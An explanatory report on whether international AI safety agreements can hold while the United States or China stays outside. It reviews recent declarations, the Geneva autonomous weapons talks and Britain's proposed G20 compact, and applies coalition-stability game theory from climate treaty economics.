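# Do international AI safety agreements hold when leading AI powers stay outside?

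## What the agreements are, who is outside them, and what it means for one to hold

An international AI safety agreement is a commitment among states to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. These commitments include testing models before release, reporting accidents, and keeping people in charge of weapons. Governments have made them since 2019, mostly as declarations without legal force. Companies in the United States and China produce most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No AI safety treaty binds either country, so a government that wants an agreement has to ask whether it can hold while one or both countries stay outside.

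As of December 2026, experts in Geneva are due to spend the next two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and wants its members to sign an AI compact in November 2027. Governments without a large AI industry will have to choose between going ahead without the United States or China and settling for whatever text both will sign.

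Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Computing power is more lopsided. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large AI computing clusters, estimated in spring 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity it had found was in the United States and about 15 percent in China, though its catalogue covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Both counts are more than a year old, so the exact shares will have changed, but no third country has come close since.

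An *outside power* is a state with a leading position in AI that has not joined a given agreement. In practice this means the United States or China, each of which has been an outside power for one agreement and a participant in another.

### From signature to obligation

A treaty goes through several stages before it binds anyone. Negotiators agree on a text and adopt it, and governments then sign it to show that they intend to join. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States made this clear for the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2002, sixteen months after signing it.

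A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which means its government formally accepts the obligations, usually after a domestic vote. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty still does not apply until it enters into force, which often requires a set number of ratifications. A *member* of a treaty is a state that has ratified it, and the members that restrain themselves together form a *coalition*. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so it is an outside power for that convention.

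A declaration skips all of this. Leaders or ministers endorse a text without a vote in any legislature, and a government that later changes its mind can ignore the text without breaking any law. This makes declarations quick to agree and easy to sign. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the former British prime minister Liz Truss objected to inviting China, arguing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" there. Her objection applies to any signatory of a declaration, including the United States. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post accepted that Truss might well be right but defended the invitation as an attempt to build consensus on the risks.

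### Staying, complying and reducing harm

Saying that an agreement "holds" can mean that its members stay in it, that they do what they promised, or that it reduces the harm it was made to reduce. One can be true without the others, so it is best to judge each separately.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, is a good example. The United States signed it and never ratified. Canada ratified and then withdrew in 2012, while the other members with limits stayed for the whole first period, from 2008 to 2012. All of those met their limits, some by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. World emissions of carbon dioxide were nevertheless about half as high again in 2012 as in 1990. Kyoto did very well on compliance and fairly well on keeping its members, and the harm grew anyway. (The growth alone does not prove that the treaty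 did nothing, since emissions might have risen further without it. The proper comparison is with a world that had no treaty, which nobody can observe.)

That comparison is even harder for AI. Climate negotiators can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a unit for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and the worst outcomes have not happened. Compliance is also harder to check, because a government can estimate another country's coal use from trade figures but cannot tell from outside how carefully a company tested a model. Past treaties are therefore a better guide to whether members would stay in an AI agreement than to whether the agreement would make anyone safer.

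### What exists

| Agreement | Date | Legally binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI principles | June 2019 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Paris AI summit statement | February 2025 | No | Refused | Signed |
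| Military AI summit document, A Coruña | February 2026 | No | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN scientific panel on AI, vote on its members | February 2026 | No duties for AI developers | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | No | Party | Party |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | November 2026 | No | Party | Party |
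| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Not yet decided | Joined the consensus, prefers non-binding rules | Joined the consensus |

Neither the United States nor China is a member of the only treaty in the table. Both have endorsed several declarations, but they don't sign every non-binding document. The United States refused the Paris statement even though it imposed no obligations, and neither power signed the equally voluntary document at A Coruña. China has stayed outside less often than the United States since 2025, but signing a declaration requires little of it and is poor evidence of what it would ratify.

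### The Trump–Xi understanding

Two of the entries are bilateral, between the United States and China, and leave all other countries outside. They began with Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, where Xi urged AI safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The governments took two modest steps, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreeing to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote AI. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said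 that China respected the American choice of words and that the parties could talk further as the technology developed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the promise in two different ways. At one point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Elsewhere in the interview he said that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human.

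A drone that picks out and attacks a single vehicle is making a military decision, but hardly launching a major operation. If the agreement covers all military decisions, the two presidents have ruled out most autonomous weapons. If it covers only major operations, they have ruled out letting a machine start a war, which neither military has much reason to want. The word "involved" is also loose, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a minute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

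In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding extends to other military decisions. The narrow version would arguably last without enforcement, because each side fears an accidental war and would want a person in the chain of command whatever the other did. But an agreement that both sides would follow anyway changes little. As long as the new understanding has no agreed wording and no inspection, nobody outside the two governments can check whether they comply.

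The understanding has not softened the rivalry either. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

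### The Geneva mandate

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a much larger group of states, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, tried to address part of the same subject in writing. The convention is a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its parties have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

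In early October, a group of seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a "draft protocol" by the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. A protocol to the convention is a separate treaty that binds the states that accept it.

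The conference kept the two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. A group of governmental experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian account that attributes the final breakdown to Russian objections at the end of an all-night session. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't show whether the United States would have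 blocked a treaty mandate by itself.

Most of the states present wanted a stronger outcome. The seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had pressed for a binding treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on one.

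Whether Switzerland is right depends on what the experts produce, and the convention's record is discouraging. According to the Guardian, it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties adopted a protocol in 2003, but that covers clearing up unexploded munitions after a war. The drafting also requires consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a strong text in 2028.

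Unlike in cases where a power stays outside, the United States and Russia took part in the Geneva talks, and their presence weakened the mandate. States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority, as others did with landmines in the 1990s. They would probably get stricter rules that the main military powers do not accept. The case for including those powers therefore depends partly on how much the rules must be weakened to get their consent.

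### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to avoid that choice. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that the country could be an "honest broker" on AI because of its ties with the European Union, the United States and China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name and some content before a committee of MPs. The government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, calls for international agreement on four "guardrails":

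- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The occasion was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it described itself as highly uncertain. It also judged that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a problem for the guardrail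 on control, since a state could sign it in good faith and have no means of making its companies comply. Incident reports and independent checks are easier to turn into duties, with deadlines and rights of access that an outsider could verify.

The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact in Manchester in November 2027, but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. The G20 has no power to make law, and its summits normally end in a declaration that every member accepts, so the compact would most likely be a declaration too. Washington and Beijing could then block wording they disliked, as Washington and Moscow could in Geneva. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the leaders who attended adopted a declaration without it.

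American support is doubtful. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). According to the same report, the American counterpart to Britain's institute has a yearly budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Burnham has noted that Trump acknowledges some of the risks while dismissing talk of an existential threat as a hoax. Xi's call in Washington for safeguards makes China look easier to persuade than the United States, but Xi has not had to accept independent checks on Chinese developers.

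*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the London international affairs institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that it needs the United States and China on board. *Breaking the deadlock* (Chatham House, 2026), an earlier report published in March, describes international coordination on AI as "close to impossible" at present because both powers put national advantage ahead of cooperation. It advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might change the two powers' minds. If both publications are right, the compact depends on American and Chinese cooperation that is unlikely to come before such a crisis.

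How far Krasodomski is right depends on what the compact is meant to achieve. Other states could sign it, stay in it and report their own incidents whatever the two powers did. Reducing the risk would be harder, because most of the dangerous work happens outside those states. When Burnham wanted to know how worried the developers were, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and arranged to call the head of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is a London laboratory owned by Google. A compact without the United States would reach most of their work only through the business they do in member countries.

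## Why states free-ride and how large a stable coalition can be

Americans would benefit from a compact's restraints even if the United States stayed outside it. If British and Korean companies test their models more carefully, an accident becomes a little less likely everywhere, including in countries that have promised nothing. Economists call this *free-riding*: enjoying the benefit of other states' restraint without sharing the burden. Small states can do this as well as outside powers. The fear is that one conspicuous free-rider will persuade the members to abandon their own restraint.

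Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled whether one state's refusal to join an agreement leads others to leave, nearly always with climate change or other cross-border pollution in mind. In most of their models, a single refusal, even by a large state, gives the others no reason to leave, but few states join in the first place.

### The two-stage game

No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must find it in its own interest to join and to stay. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco set out the standard approach to this problem in 1993. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly pessimistic result, that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

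The game has two stages. First, every state decides whether to join the coalition. Then the members jointly choose how much to restrain themselves to maximise their combined welfare, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Modellers solve the game backwards, working out what every possible coalition would do in the second stage and then asking which states would want to be in it. They usually assume that members keep their promises, so only membership is in doubt.

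The test for a *stable coalition* comes from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. Write M(k) for what a member gets when the coalition has k members, and O(k) for what an outsider gets. The coalition is stable if two conditions hold:

- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

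A state considering leaving assumes that the others will remain members, but not that they will keep doing as much as before. The example below depends on this second point.

### Ten states and one refusal

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) uses a simple version in which each state either restrains itself or does not. In an example with ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses 10, and every state, including that one, gains 3. A state that restrains itself alone ends up 7 worse off, so none does. If all ten did, each would gain 30 and lose 10, and the world would be 200 better off.

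In a coalition of k states, each member gains 3k from restraint and gives up 10. Restraint is worthwhile for members only if 3k is at least 10, so the coalition needs at least four members. With three, each would give up 10 to gain 9, so they would not exercise restraint.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
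| 6 | 8 | 18 | 120 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 140 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

Only the coalition of four passes both tests. If one of the four left, the remaining three would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2, so it stays. A fifth state gets 12 outside and would get 5 inside, so it stays out, even though joining would raise the world's total payoff by 20. Larger coalitions fail for the same reason. A member of a group of five would get 12 instead of 5 by leaving, because the other four would continue to restrain themselves.

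Outsiders do six times as well as members, so every state wants to be one of the six that stay out. Barrett compares this to a game of chicken and points out that the order of moves matters. If the states choose one after another, the first six refuse and the last four have to join. A government can therefore secure a place outside the agreement by announcing early and credibly that it will never sign.

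Now suppose that one state refuses to join whatever the payoffs. Four of the other nine still join, because their costs and benefits have not changed, and the world total is still 80. The best attainable total falls from 200 to 180. It would fall further if the refusing state's restraint mattered more than that of the others. If its restraint were worth 9 to every state instead of 3, at the same cost, full cooperation would be worth 260 with it and 180 without it. The same four-member coalition would still form, because each member compares the 3k it gains from the coalition's restraint with its own cost of 10, and the outside power affects neither number. The coalition survives up to six refusals but fails at the seventh, which leaves only three willing states.

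So in this model, when a power stays outside, the agreement loses the benefit of that power's restraint but still holds among the other states. This result requires that the benefits of each state's restraint simply add up. It fails for weakest-link risks, which are controlled only as well as the least careful actor controls them. It also ignores competitive loss, the wealth or security that members give up because a rival does not restrain itself.

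### Large coalitions where there is little to gain

The number four comes from dividing the cost by the benefit and rounding up. Changing the cost, and keeping the benefit at 3, changes everything else:

| Cost of restraint | States that join | World total | Total if all ten joined | Refusals the coalition survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 52 | 260 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 6 |
| 16 | 6 | 84 | 140 | 4 |
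| 22 | 8 | 64 | 80 | 2 |
| 28 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

When a state gives up little by restraining itself, two states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other eight can free-ride. When it gives up nearly as much as the total gain to all ten, restraint is worthwhile only if every state takes part. Each state then knows that leaving would end the agreement, so all ten join, but they gain very little. Barrett shows that this pattern holds generally in the model. In an extreme example from the same paper, 150 countries can all cooperate when each gives up 149 by restraining itself and every country, itself included, gains 1 from that restraint. Each country ends up better off by 1.

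The last column matters most for an agreement without the leading powers. A state's refusal to join has little effect on the coalition of two, but a single refusal destroys the coalition of ten. An agreement that makes sense only if every state joins is easy to hold together once they have all joined, but any one of them can block it by refusing.

Stable coalitions are equally small in models where states choose how much to cut and damage grows faster as pollution rises. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, report that at most two states join if all states choose emissions at the same time, and at most four if the coalition moves first and outsiders react. These limits are the same for any number of countries. One reason is that a larger coalition takes more of the world's damage into account and so requires deeper cuts from each member,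 which makes leaving more tempting.

Barrett's 1994 model can produce larger coalitions because it lets a country cut more than it emits. In *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, Osmani and Tol (2006) work through an example with ten countries, five of which join. World welfare rises from 7,255 to 7,279, compared with 7,377 under full cooperation, so the coalition secures about a fifth of the possible gain.

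The threat of punishment does not hold a larger group together. Barrett models states that meet repeatedly and threaten to suspend their own restraint if one of them cheats. With the numbers used here, full cooperation is again possible among at most four states. If one of ten stopped cooperating, the other nine would still get 17 each by carrying on, and they would have to give that up to punish the offender. The offender can guess that they would rather not. Assuming perfect compliance does not raise the limit either, so Barrett thinks free-riding constrains treaties more than cheating does.

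### States that differ in size and exposure

A model of ten identical states does not fit the United States and China. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) models countries that differ only in population. In its model, a more populous country keeps more of the benefit of its own restraint at home, so it has more reason to act. A coalition has at most two members, and the largest country is always one of them. If the largest country has more than twice the population of the second largest, it acts alone and all the others free-ride.

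This model does not fit the claim that an outside power is free-riding. In the model, the largest state contributes and the small states shirk, whereas with AI the middle-sized states are asking for rules and the largest state is refusing. If the United States has the most to lose from an AI disaster in absolute terms, free-riding is probably a minor part of its reluctance. Its government may think the risk is small, fear falling behind China, or listen to its own industry.

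Schmidt and colleagues found a similar mismatch in climate policy. If countries consider only their own people, their carbon prices should be proportional to population, and the American price should be about 33 times the Swedish one. In 2020 the average price per tonne was about $0.73 in the United States and $67 in Sweden. Across 195 countries, those with larger populations did not tend to have higher prices. Among the 40 countries that priced carbon at all, this remained true after allowing for income, reliance on fossil fuels and other differences. The test is somewhat unfair to the United States, which relies more on subsidies and regulation than on carbon prices. Still, if free-riding were as strong as it is supposed to be, the data should show some sign of it.

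Countries also differ in how much emissions harm them. Diamantoudi and colleagues divide countries into two types, one more exposed than the other, and find that still no more than two join. A pair with one country of each type is stable only if the types are almost identical. When the gap is wider, both members must be of the same type, and in one example with five countries of each type, no pair is stable. But the number of members is a poor measure of harm. Total emissions in that example are 60, compared with about 67 in a world of ten less exposed countries where a pair does cooperate, because the more exposed countries cut emissions on their own.

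Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw found in 2013 that coalitions can be much larger when countries differ both in what they gain from polluting and in what they suffer from it. However, the extra members are countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little, according to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). These countries contribute little, so the agreement grows but emissions barely fall. An AI treaty could go wrong similarly if most of its members had no frontier developers. Those members would give up almost nothing by signing, because they would have almost nothing to restrain.

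Differences between states can help an agreement if those with a lot to gain compensate those with little. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) applies the theory to space debris. It builds on a model by Matthew McGinty in which unequal states form larger coalitions and make such payments through a permit system. For AI, the states that want rules would have to pay the states where the industry is based, and it is hard to picture Britain or Brazil compensating American AI companies for slowing down.

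### What a leaver expects the others to do

These results all assume that when one state leaves, the others stay in the agreement. Two rival assumptions lead to different conclusions about an absent power.

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed the more drastic one in the 1990s, under the name *gamma-core*. They assume that if any state leaves the coalition of all states, the coalition dissolves and every state acts alone. In the ten-state example, a leaver would then get 0 instead of 20, so nobody leaves and all ten cooperate. Where states are unequal, payments must ensure that each gains. The threat is weak because carrying it out would badly hurt the nine remaining states, which would get 17 each by continuing to cooperate and 0 by giving up. If a power still refuses on principle, the assumption, taken literally, means there is no agreement at all.

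The other assumption, *farsighted stability*, lies between these two. A state considering leaving takes into account how many others would follow. In the table for the ten states, a member of a group of seven gets 11. If it leaves, others will follow until four remain, and it will then get 12 as an outsider, so it leaves. A member of a group of eight gets 14, which is more than the 12 it would get after the same series of departures, so it stays. In a group of nine or ten, a state that leaves can expect departures to stop at eight and get 24 as an outsider. Under this assumption, coalitions of four and eight are both stable.

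| If one state leaves, the others | Stable coalition if all ten are willing | If one power refuses on principle |
|---|---|---|
| remain members | 4 | 4 |
| all give up | 10 | None |
| may leave too, and the leaver foresees it | 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 |

Under farsighted stability, the first two refusals do not shrink the coalition, because a coalition of eight leaves two states outside anyway. A third refusal leaves only seven willing states. A coalition of seven is not stable, so membership drops to four. Powers that stay outside could therefore seem harmless for some time before one more refusal halves the membership.

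The Kyoto Protocol is some evidence against the gamma-core assumption, because the remaining members kept the agreement in place when the United States refused to ratify it and when Canada withdrew. It doesn't help us choose between the other two assumptions, because nobody knows how many moves ahead those governments were looking.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models more farsighted states, which weigh the whole future course of the negotiations. They can sign and cancel agreements over time, and smaller agreements can be nested within larger ones. Once all states have signed a common agreement, they never dissolve it, however patient they are. Reaching that agreement is harder because every state must sign. Heitzig proves that the states always reach it if there are three of them or if they care little about the future, but leaves the general case open. Patience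 makes agreement less certain because a patient state loses little by holding out for a better share.

In this model, a power that never signs can block the global agreement, but the others can still make smaller ones. Heitzig does not analyse the case where one state withdraws and the rest stay coordinated, which is more pressing for AI. The model also allows unlimited payments between states, and Heitzig notes that much of the argument for reaching full agreement fails without them.

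### Making it costly to leave

Grabisch and colleagues add something simpler, a penalty for leaving a coalition. Their example has four countries, three that suffer from pollution and one that does not. Countries join or leave one at a time, and the more a country would gain from a move, the more likely it is to make it. Without a penalty, the process always ends with a coalition of two affected countries. The coalition of all four falls apart because the unaffected country's payoff is about 3.08 inside it and 4.5 outside.

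A charge of 1.424 closes that gap and makes the coalition of all four stable. The authors think of the charge as damage to a country's reputation, which would have to be heavy, equal to almost a third of what the unexposed country gets outside the coalition. Even then, all four end up together only if the unexposed country joins first, which happens 19 percent of the time. In the other 81 percent, the process still stops at a pair. The authors argue that farsighted countries would choose the route that leads to the full coalition, since three do better and none does worse.

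But the first step on that route relies on an odd convention, which sets every country's payoff at zero before any has joined. The first country to join therefore appears to gain its entire national payoff. Without this convention, the unexposed country would have no reason to join first.

An exit cost also applies only to states that have joined. It could discourage Canada or Japan from following the United States out of an AI agreement, but it would not affect the United States if that country had never signed.

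### Why real treaties have more members

Some environmental treaties include nearly every country, which fits the theory's limit of two to four members if those treaties require little. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, points to what members promise. At the time of that survey, 186 parties had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no specific emissions limits, while 38 industrialised countries had originally accepted limits under Kyoto. The few studies that had measured the effect of pollution treaties suggested that members cut emissions by little more than they would have done anyway. The AI declarations that both Washington and Beijing have endorsed look similar in that they have many signatories and impose few duties.

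The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is hard to reconcile with this account. Only 26 countries signed at first, but nearly all have since joined and accepted its later, stricter amendments. Osmani and Tol concede that the standard model cannot explain this, but Barrett explains it by changing the model's costs and benefits. The ban was worth so much more to industrial countries than it cost that each would have wanted it even if no other country acted. In the ten-state example, this corresponds to restraint costing less than 3. The remaining problems were bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to non-members, which the protocol addressed with money and trade restrictions.

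Finus lists other forces that the simplest game omits. A government may care about its reputation or get something in return under a separate agreement. A treaty can also be written to bind nobody until enough states have joined. Outsiders may form a second coalition, and Osmani and Tol find that two agreements do far better than one when there are few countries and the damage is high. China could lead its own AI agreement while staying outside a Western one. The models also assume that each government acts for its citizens' welfare, and they leave out domestic politics. In a survey of climate experts cited by Schmidt and colleagues, opposition from special interests came out as the most important obstacle, and respondents rated free-riding as very important less often than most other obstacles.

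### From pollution to AI

Two of the assumptions that Osmani and Tol list are especially doubtful for AI. The first is that every state knows what restraint is worth to every other state, yet governments disagree about whether advanced AI is an existential danger or a hoax. The second is that states can see instantly and at no cost how much restraint others exercise, but they cannot see inside one another's laboratories.

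The number of players may matter even more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through devices built into computer chips, describes AI development as a race between two states or blocs. Both avoid the major risks if they hold back, but if either defects, the race starts again and both face a possible catastrophe. In that setting, an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, which reverses Barrett's result for many states. A defector in a two-sided race cannot benefit from the other side's restraint for long, because the other side starts racing again. A two-party agreement also cannot survive if either party refuses to take part.

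Whether AI is closer to the ten-state game or the two-state race depends on what the remaining states can achieve by themselves. In the example, nine states that each give up 10 can sustain a coalition only if each state's restraint is worth at least 1.1 to every member. Restraint by countries with hardly any frontier developers may be worth much less than that, but those countries would also give up much less than 10. Whether a coalition forms depends on the ratio of what a state's restraint is worth to each member to what that state gives up, and nobody has estimated this ratio for AI.

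## How the kind of risk changes what a partial agreement can do

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint makes the world a little safer whatever the others do. Carbon dioxide works like that, since a tonne that Sweden does not emit stays out of the air even while American emissions rise. AI may work differently. If one system that escaped human control could do enormous damage everywhere, restraint by nine states would do little to protect them while the tenth was careless.

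### Three forms of risk

A risk is *additive* when every state's restraint reduces it and the reductions add up. Nearly all the climate models in the previous section assume this.

With a *weakest-link* risk, the least careful actor determines how safe everyone is. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) describes how the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with an imaginary island called Anarchia. On this circular island, each citizen owns a slice from the centre to the sea and chooses how high to build the dike on it. Floods come in at the lowest point, so building higher than the lowest dike adds no protection. Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* gives smallpox as a real example. As long as the disease circulated in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating.

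A risk is *rivalrous* when restraint also makes a state fall behind those that carry on. The ten-state example left out this competitive loss. A problem can be both rivalrous and weakest-link, because rivalry concerns what a state loses through restraint, while the additive and weakest-link forms concern what restraint achieves.

### Ten states with one power outside

In the example, a state that exercises restraint loses 10 and gives every state, including itself, 3. If one power refuses to join and the risk is additive, four of the other nine states form a coalition, and each member has a net gain of 2.

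Now suppose that each member also loses 4 because the outside power takes some of its customers or gains a military edge over it. Each member then loses a total of 14 through restraint. In a coalition of four, each member would gain only 12, so the smallest worthwhile coalition has five members, each gaining 15 and losing 14. In general, a coalition of k members is worthwhile if 3k is at least 10 plus the competitive loss.

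| Competitive loss per member | Members needed | Each member ends up with | Further refusals the coalition survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | No coalition pays | – | – |

If the loss is 17, all nine together would just break even. If it is higher, they would lose by restraining themselves, and the agreement breaks down. If it is lower, it has the same effect as any other increase in what members give up through restraint, making the coalition bigger but more fragile.

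The table simplifies by using the same fixed loss for every state. A state with no AI industry would lose almost nothing by joining, while Britain or South Korea might lose a lot. The loss might also shrink as membership grows, because members do not fall behind one another. In that case the last few states would find it easier to join than the first few.

Under a pure weakest-link risk, the nine gain nothing from an agreement of any size. Each would give up 10 for a benefit that the outside power cancels, so none restrains itself. If the outside power were willing to join, this risk would be the easiest to handle, because a state that left would lose the whole benefit and so could not free-ride.

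*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) models this form of risk with the two-stage game that climate economists use. Identical states need no treaty, since each wants the same level of protection and has no reason to provide less. When states differ, the one with the least interest in protection sets the level and the rest match it. A treaty cannot change that unless the keener states pay the reluctant one. With such payments, even a coalition of all states can be stable, but the differences that make it stable tend to leave little to gain from cooperating.

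Even in the easy case, where everyone wants the same outcome and only needs to trust the others, real people do not cooperate very well. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus ran an experiment in which groups of eight repeatedly chose numbers from 1 to 7. If everyone chose 7, each earned 130, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10. In many earlier experiments of this kind, choices drifted downwards because players did not trust one another. In this one, players could form a voluntary group that adopted the lowest number any member proposed. This stopped the drift and raised the numbers, but not to the best level. Cooperation would probably be harder under an AI agreement, because an outside power may not want what the members want.

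### Which AI problems take which form

Each participant in incident reporting usually adds some benefit, regardless of who else takes part. A British company's report of a dangerous fault can help developers anywhere, even if American companies file no reports. Testing standards are similar, since each well-tested model removes one source of accidents. A coalition without the United States or China can therefore do some good, but not much, because most frontier models come from those two countries.

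Misuse of widely available models is closer to a weakest-link risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people in any country can run it, so one permissive state is enough to spread the capability. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), observes that open models have consistently closed the gap with the frontier within months. If an outside power allows such releases, the members' restraint gives them only those months. They can still use the time to repair software or prepare hospitals, and these defences help the country that pays for them even if no other country does the same.

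Military advantage is the clearest rivalrous case. A member that insists on human approval for every strike may respond more slowly than an enemy that does not. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, extend this reasoning to AI in general, arguing that if the United States accepted limits on its industry, other countries would use the opportunity to catch up or "race ahead". Any member that competes with an outside power could make the same argument. It is weaker for duties that barely slow a company down, such as reporting accidents, than for a pause in development.

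Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. Whether it is a weakest-link risk depends on what happens after the first careful developer succeeds, and the AI race models make different assumptions about this.

### Whether the outside power speeds up or slows down

In the ten-state example, the outside power behaves the same way whatever the coalition does, but a real power would probably react. Restraint is a *strategic substitute* if the outside power responds to more restraint by the coalition with less of its own, and a *strategic complement* if it responds with more.

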